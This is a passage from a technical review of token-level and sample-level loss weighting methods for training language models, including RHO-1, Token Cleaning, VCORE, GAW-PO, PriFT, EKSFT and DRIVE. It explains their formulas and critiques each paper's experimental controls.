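An influential early method dates from 2024. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, first trained a reference model on a small, carefully chosen dataset. For mathematics, this was half a billion tokens, some of them written by GPT models. They then continued training their main model on 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. At each step they kept the loss only for the tokens with the highest excess loss:

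excess loss = loss under the model in training − loss under the reference model

Suppose a token has a loss of 0.1 under the model in training and 0.05 under the reference model. Its excess loss, the difference between the two, is only 0.05 because the model in training already predicts it well. A random serial number might have losses of 6.0 and 5.9, an excess loss of only 0.1, because training on good data barely helps a model predict it. A token with losses of 3.0 and 1.0 has a much higher excess loss of 2.0, because the reference model learned to predict it from good data and the model in training hasn't yet.

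Lin and colleagues applied the method to TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, keeping 60% of tokens, and to Mistral-7B, keeping 70%. On nine benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, TinyLlama averaged 38.1% accuracy, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages. Mistral averaged 66.2%, compared with 55.8%. Training TinyLlama on 80 billion tokens of more general text improved results on 15 benchmarks by an average of 6.8%.

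These comparisons favour the new method because the ordinary models had no access to the curated data, while the new method's models gained some of its benefit through the tokens the reference model selected. When Lin and colleagues used no curated data, the average improvement was at most 3.3%. The advantage also shrank after they fine-tuned both versions on 69,000 worked solutions. On the MATH benchmark, it fell from 11.6 percentage points to 2.2 for TinyLlama and from 8.8 to 3.4 for Mistral. The method also requires more computation than the number of selected tokens suggests. The model still processes every token, and training the reference model and scoring the corpus with it add roughly 40% to the run's computation if both models are the same size.

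Lin and colleagues suggest that the method works partly by skipping noisy tokens. A later experiment with deliberate errors by Yuan and colleagues casts some doubt on this, because masking the loss on plausible wrong tokens undid none of the damage those tokens caused. The method may therefore help more by choosing tokens worth learning than by avoiding bad ones.

Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, brought the idea to supervised fine-tuning and described the loss gap as a form of influence. Let w be the weights of a base model and w′ the weights after training it on good data. They score a token by ℓ(w) − ℓ(w′), the amount by which that training lowered its loss. If the training consisted of small steps with gradients G₁, G₂ and so on, then

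ℓ(w) − ℓ(w′) ≈ η Σ ∇ℓ(wₖ)·Gₖ, summed over the steps k

Each term is a dot product between the token's gradient and the gradient of the good data. Because a dot product is the same in either order, it also predicts how much a step on the token would have lowered the loss on the good data. The gap therefore approximates a first-order in-run value without computing a gradient for any token. But the gradients come from the run that produced the better model, not the run in which the developer will use the scores. Pang and colleagues also allow the two models to have different architectures, as long as they share a vocabulary. If the architectures differ, the approximation no longer applies, and the gap shows only which tokens the better model predicts better.

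In the fixed version of Token Cleaning, one pair of models scores the whole dataset once. The self-evolving version splits the data into parts and fine-tunes the base model on all the tokens of the first part. The resulting model is compared with the base model to score the tokens of the second part, then trains on the tokens that are kept. This repeats for each remaining part, and the last model is the final product. According to the paper's text, every model is compared with the original base model, but the printed algorithm compares each model with the one just before it, which would favour tokens the model has only just begun to learn.

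Pang and colleagues report that cleaning consistently improved performance on downstream tasks. They also derive an upper limit on the error from training on all M tokens, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

error ≤ share of tokens with a wrong label + √(2 ln(4/δ)/M)

A token has a "wrong label" here if it counts towards the loss when it shouldn't, or doesn't count when it should. With ten million tokens and δ = 0.05, the second term is only about 0.001. If the same limit held for a cleaned dataset, dropping half of the tokens would raise that term to 0.0013, so even a tiny improvement in label quality would justify dropping them. But the derivation treats tokens as independent. Tokens in the same text are far from independent, so the formula understates what a developer loses by discarding data.

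The fixed version ranks all tokens in the dataset together, so a sample may lose all its tokens. A rule for choosing tokens can therefore also filter out whole samples, and some of its benefit may come from this filtering.

### The best weights for one step

A loss gap requires a better model to compare with. *VCORE* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates which token weights would make the next training step most effective. The paper applies this to fine-tuning on long chains of reasoning, where a single solution may be thousands of tokens long.

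For a sample with n tokens, let qₜ be the weight of token t, with the weights adding up to 1. Let sₜ be the dot product of the token's gradient with the gradient of the average training loss. To first order, a step with learning rate η lowers that loss by η Σ qₜsₜ. By this estimate, putting all the weight on the token with the highest sₜ would lower the loss the most, but it would make training very unstable. Gong and colleagues therefore limit how far the weights can move from equal weights, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence Σ qₜ ln(nqₜ).

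At the optimum, moving a little weight from one token to another must gain exactly as much as it costs in divergence. This means that sₜ − (1/τ) ln(nqₜ) is the same for every token, where τ depends on how strict the limit is. Solving for the weights gives

qₜ = exp(τsₜ) / Σ exp(τsⱼ), summed over all tokens j in the sample

For three tokens with dot products of 2, 0 and −1, and τ = 0.5, the weights are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The weighted average of the dot products is 1.12, compared with 0.33 under equal weights. The third token keeps some weight even though training on it is harmful, because an exponential is never zero.

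Computing every sₜ directly would take a backward pass for each token. Gong and colleagues avoid this with a trial step. They draw a separate batch of 32 training samples, compute its gradient G, and move the weights a tiny distance ε against it. Then they compare each token's loss before and after:

sₜ ≈ [ℓₜ(w) − ℓₜ(w − εG)] / ε

Grosse and colleagues use this shortcut for influence functions, and it gives loss-term scores for all the tokens at once. By a rough count, each update still takes more than twice the usual computation. The scores also depend on which 32 samples the program happens to draw.

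This method uses the training data itself as its target, so a token scores well if it helps the model learn other training text, including its flaws. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the weights could favour misleading patterns that give away the final answer.

They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, separately for mathematics and coding. The LLaMA model trained on 32,000 solutions per subject and the Qwen3 models on 3,200. They compared VCORE with ordinary fine-tuning and with DFT, a method by Wu and colleagues that multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token. The table shows average accuracy, weighting tests in the training subject and tests of broader knowledge equally.

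| Method | All four models | The three Qwen3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.0 | 35.8 |
| Random 20% of tokens | 28.8 | 35.5 |
| DFT | 30.0 | 37.9 |
| VCORE | 31.0 | 37.9 |

VCORE's lead over DFT comes entirely from the LLaMA model, which scored zero on both coding tests after training with DFT. On the Qwen3 models, the two methods tied overall. VCORE did better in the training subject, while DFT did better on broader knowledge for the two larger models. Gong and colleagues tried four settings of VCORE for each model and subject and reported the best, which may account for part of its advantage.

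The random baseline trained on only 20% of tokens, the final answer plus a random selection of the rest, and performed about as well as training on all of them. Training on far fewer tokens therefore seems to do little harm in long solutions. But the baseline is a poor test of VCORE's choices, because VCORE trains on every token.

### Dividing by the number of tokens

When a developer masks some tokens, the total loss sums over fewer terms, and the effect on training depends on what the program divides that sum by. Suppose a batch has a short sample of 100 tokens and a long one of 900, and a selection rule keeps 50 tokens from the first and 150 from the second.

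| Divide the loss by | Weight of a kept token, short sample | Weight of a kept token, long sample | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 1,000 tokens | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| The 200 kept tokens | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 |
| The kept tokens in each sample, then average the samples | 0.010 | 0.0033 | 1 |

Dividing the summed loss by the original number of tokens leaves each kept token's weight unchanged and shrinks the total weight. Lin and colleagues divide by the number kept, which makes each kept token count five times as much in this example and 1.67 times as much with their 60% selection for TinyLlama. Averaging within samples gives a token in the short sample three times the weight of one in the long sample, whatever their scores. VCORE's weights add up to 1 in each sample, so they also favor tokens in short samples. Pang and colleagues give one formula that pools all kept tokens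 and another, in their theoretical analysis, that averages within samples first.

With plain stochastic gradient descent, multiplying the loss by five has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by five. Adam's rescaling largely cancels such a factor. Most of the models here train with a variant of Adam, so the choice between the first two rows should matter little for them if the kept fraction stays constant. It matters more if the fraction changes from batch to batch, or if the loss has a second part that the division does not apply to.

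VCORE's weights raise a related problem, since putting most of the weight on a few tokens leaves fewer terms to average out and makes the updates more erratic. If all the weight fell on one of n unrelated tokens, the variance of the predicted improvement would be n times as large as with equal weights. Gong and colleagues multiply the loss by a factor (1/√n in this extreme case) that restores the equal-weight variance. Without this correction, the training loss of their 4-billion-parameter model spiked repeatedly.

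### Choosing tokens or weakening the penalty

Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. Much of a rejected response may be good, such as the correct steps before an arithmetic slip, but DPO penalises those tokens too. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) reduces the penalty on rejected tokens whose gradients resemble those of preferred responses.

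They compute the dot product of each rejected token's gradient with two directions, one from the preferred response in the same pair and one averaged over the whole dataset. The larger of the two is the token's score sₜ. They then divide by the largest absolute score in the response and convert the result into a weight:

wₜ = σ(−sₜ / max |s|), where σ is the logistic function

The ratio lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Every token therefore receives some penalty, but less than it would under ordinary DPO.

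To build the preferred direction, Dutulescu and colleagues divide each token's gradient by 2(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for that token. This keeps a few surprising tokens from dominating the direction. Apart from the factor of 2, it is the log-odds correction that Yu and colleagues use to find the sources of facts. To save computation, Dutulescu and colleagues measure gradients only in a small set of added parameters and score all the tokens of a response in one pass per direction. Scoring about 209,000 response pairs took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but they can reuse the token weights in later runs.

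With DPO's constant β at 0.1, a common setting, the open language model Olmo-3-7B averaged 42.0% on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and knowledge after training with GAW-PO. It averaged 41.0% with ordinary DPO and 41.3% with TIS-DPO, the next-best method. However, GAW-PO's learning rate was five times that of DPO and TIS-DPO, which could explain a difference this small.

A lower β lets the model move further from its starting point. With equal learning rates, DPO lost almost all its ability at β = 0.002, while GAW-PO had its best result. GAW-PO may have done better because it protects the right tokens, or simply because its weights average 0.489, which roughly halves the penalty on rejected responses. Adam wouldn't cancel this reduction, because the preferred responses keep their full weight.

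Dutulescu and colleagues tested the explanations with two controls. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, and the other drew each weight at random between 0 and 1.

| Training at β = 0.002 | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) | Average of the other 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-aligned weights | 47.8 | 75.4 | 45.1 |
| Uniform weights | 45.7 | 62.4 | 44.1 |
| Random weights | 44.5 | 53.9 | 43.5 |

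The model scored 39.9% before preference training, so uniform weights achieved about three quarters of GAW-PO's improvement. Most of the protection against collapse therefore comes from weakening the penalty, which uses no information about individual tokens. The aligned weights scored 2.09 percentage points higher than uniform weights and 3.36 points higher than random ones.

More than half of that 2.09-point gain comes from HumanEval+, and without it the lead over uniform weights is about 1.0 point. Results on HumanEval+ were erratic. A variant of GAW-PO that replaced the dataset-wide direction with two others also fell to 63.0% on it, even though its weights were gradient-aligned too. The random weights are also more spread out than GAW-PO's, which may explain part of their disadvantage. Shuffling GAW-PO's weights among the tokens would be a better control.

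### Should a model train on hard tokens?

Many selection methods use only the model's predictions, which take less computation than gradients. The two usual measures are the probability of the actual next token and the entropy of the prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many options. Rules based on these measures can lead to opposite choices of tokens.

Suppose at one position the model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and five others 0.02 each, and the text continues with one of the five. The model's top prediction is confident but wrong. At another position, ten words have probabilities of about 0.1, and the text continues with the one that has a slightly higher probability than the rest, so the top prediction is right despite its low confidence.

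| Rule | Confident and wrong | Unsure and right |
|---|---|---|
| DFT: weight by current probability | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| EAFT: weight by entropy | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| EKSFT: mask high entropy | Probably keep | Probably mask |
| PriFT-mass: compare with the alternatives | Mask | Keep |

*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning should favour tokens that were already plausible under the original model, because fitting the others distorts the model's existing knowledge. The PriFT-prob variant weights each token by its probability under the original model. PriFT-mass adds up the original model's probabilities for every token no more likely than the actual one, and keeps the actual token if the total is at least 0.5. In the example, the total is 0.1 at the first position and 1 at the second, so PriFT-mass keeps only the second token.

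DFT and PriFT-prob both weight each token by its probability p, which at the start of training favours tokens of medium difficulty rather than the easiest ones. The ordinary loss already scales a token's log-odds gradient by 1 − p, so multiplying by p gives p(1 − p). This factor is largest at p = 0.5 and equally small at 0.01 and 0.99.

One *PriFT* experiment compares equal-sized selections of tokens. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions, each time using only half of the answer tokens. They measured probability and entropy with either the original model or the model in training.

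| Half of the tokens kept | Chosen by the original model | Chosen by the model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 30.6 | 27.3 |
| Least probable | 35.7 | 33.8 |
| Highest entropy | 33.9 | 31.0 |
| Lowest entropy | 27.4 | 24.3 |

Accuracy was 31.4% without fine-tuning and 33.4% after training on all tokens. Training on the harder half of the tokens beat training on the easier half by five to seven points in every comparison. The least probable half did almost as well as PriFT-prob's weighting, at 35.8%. This fits poorly with the argument that improbable tokens harm training. Perhaps only the most improbable ones are harmful, while the moderately hard ones contain most of the medical knowledge.

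The table gives much better support to another of Wang and colleagues' claims, that the scores should come from the original model. When a model's own current probabilities set the weights, tokens that are already probable get larger updates and become more probable still, while the rest get less and less training. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they fine-tuned on 100,000 mathematical solutions, DFT and PriFT-prob differ only in whether the probability comes from the current model or the original one. Average accuracy over 16 attempts was 35.9% for DFT and 39.7% for PriFT-prob. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts was 53.9% for DFT and 68.6% for PriFT-prob, so DFT seems to have narrowed the range of solutions the model produces. Taking the weights from a larger mathematical model was no better, which suggests that a stronger reference isn't always more useful.

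PriFT-mass had the highest average accuracy on this task, 40.7%, compared with 36.7% for TALR, the best earlier method, and 23.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. To check whether the scale of the weights explained this lead, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the weights rescaled to average 1 in each batch. PriFT-mass still led, but its margin over the best earlier method fell from 4.0 points to 2.0. When they rescaled the weights within each sequence instead, the margin was 3.1 points.

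In coding, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 51.8% to 43.9%. PriFT-prob reached 55.3%, 11.4 points above ordinary fine-tuning but only 3.4 points above the original model. Much of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning may therefore come from damaging the model less. Consistent with this, its advantage in mathematics was smaller when the training data came from a model in the same family, and the model being trained therefore had less to adapt to.

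Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, take the opposite view of uncertain tokens. Their method, EKSFT, prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which works better if the model still tries varied solutions. Training the model to copy one option where its predictions are spread over many reduces that variety. EKSFT masks the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and the 20% on which the model's predictions have moved furthest from the original ones, about 27% in total because the two sets overlap. On these tokens, it adds a penalty for moving away from the original model and a reward for keeping the entropy high.

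They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 3,000 solutions to math problems, then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 43,000 other problems. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition problems.

| Method | 4B, fine-tuned | 4B, after reinforcement learning | 8B, fine-tuned | 8B, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.0 | 45.8 | 39.1 | 48.3 |
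| Best earlier variant | 40.8 | 45.9 | 41.0 | 49.1 |
| EKSFT | 41.7 | 47.4 | 43.1 | 51.1 |

EKSFT's gains come from combining masking with the two added terms. With masking alone, the fine-tuned models scored 39.4% and 41.3%, and the smaller model did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. Applying the added terms to every token without masking gave 39.2% and 40.5%.

Liu and colleagues also masked tokens at random, which reduced the smaller model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition from 46.3% to 35.0%. They conclude that EKSFT's choice of tokens is what matters. But this control masked only 10% of tokens, far fewer than EKSFT. The size of the drop is also surprising, because Gong and colleagues masked 80% at random with little effect. The added terms, which the control applied to the randomly chosen tokens, may have caused some of the drop.

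The paper also leaves the normalization unclear. Its main formula divides the loss on the kept tokens by the number of kept tokens, but its printed algorithm divides that loss by the number of masked tokens. With 27% of tokens masked, the second version makes the loss about 2.7 times as large relative to the added terms.

The *PriFT* and EKSFT results don't directly contradict each other. Keeping the more uncertain half of the tokens helped in a medical task, while masking roughly the most uncertain quarter, combined with the added terms, helped in mathematics. Liu and colleagues also trained for up to eight passes over a small dataset, which increases the risk of memorising a particular wording. A developer can't assume that a rule for hard tokens will carry over from one subject or training stage to another.

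### Weighting whole samples

Many of the same ideas work with one weight per sample. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DRIVE*, score each sample by

c = (1 − λ) × current loss − λ × loss under the original model

The first part favours samples the model has yet to learn, and the second favours samples on which the original model had low loss, which should reduce forgetting. By default, λ falls from 1 to 0 during fine-tuning, so training first favours familiar samples, much as PriFT favours familiar tokens, and ends by favouring difficult ones. At λ = 0.5, the score is half of Rho-1's excess loss, with the original model as the reference.

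Liu and colleagues use the linearity axiom of the Shapley value to justify adding the two parts. The axiom applies to sums of Shapley values, but the two losses are only proxies for them. In their tests, loss-based scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with Shapley estimates from a validation set.

Like VCORE, DRIVE limits how far the weights diverge from a starting distribution, which makes them exponential in the score. It adds a diversity term that gives a sample more weight if the model's internal representation of it differs from those of other recent samples, so near-copies get less weight. For example, if the representations of ten samples share a direction that no others use and all weights are equal, each sample gets a tenth of the bonus that a unique sample would. To limit computation, DRIVE compares each batch only with the 128 most recent samples, so it misses copies that are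 further apart.

Liu and colleagues report better overall performance than other methods on both image classifiers and language models.

None of the experiments described here compares token-level and sample-level methods on an equal number of trained tokens. The medical experiment compares equal halves, but chooses tokens in every case. GAW-PO's uniform control matches the average weight of rejected tokens, but gives every response the same weight instead of scoring each one separately. A direct test would add up the token scores in each sample, keep the best samples until they contained as many tokens as the token-level selection, and train separately on each set with the same normalization.
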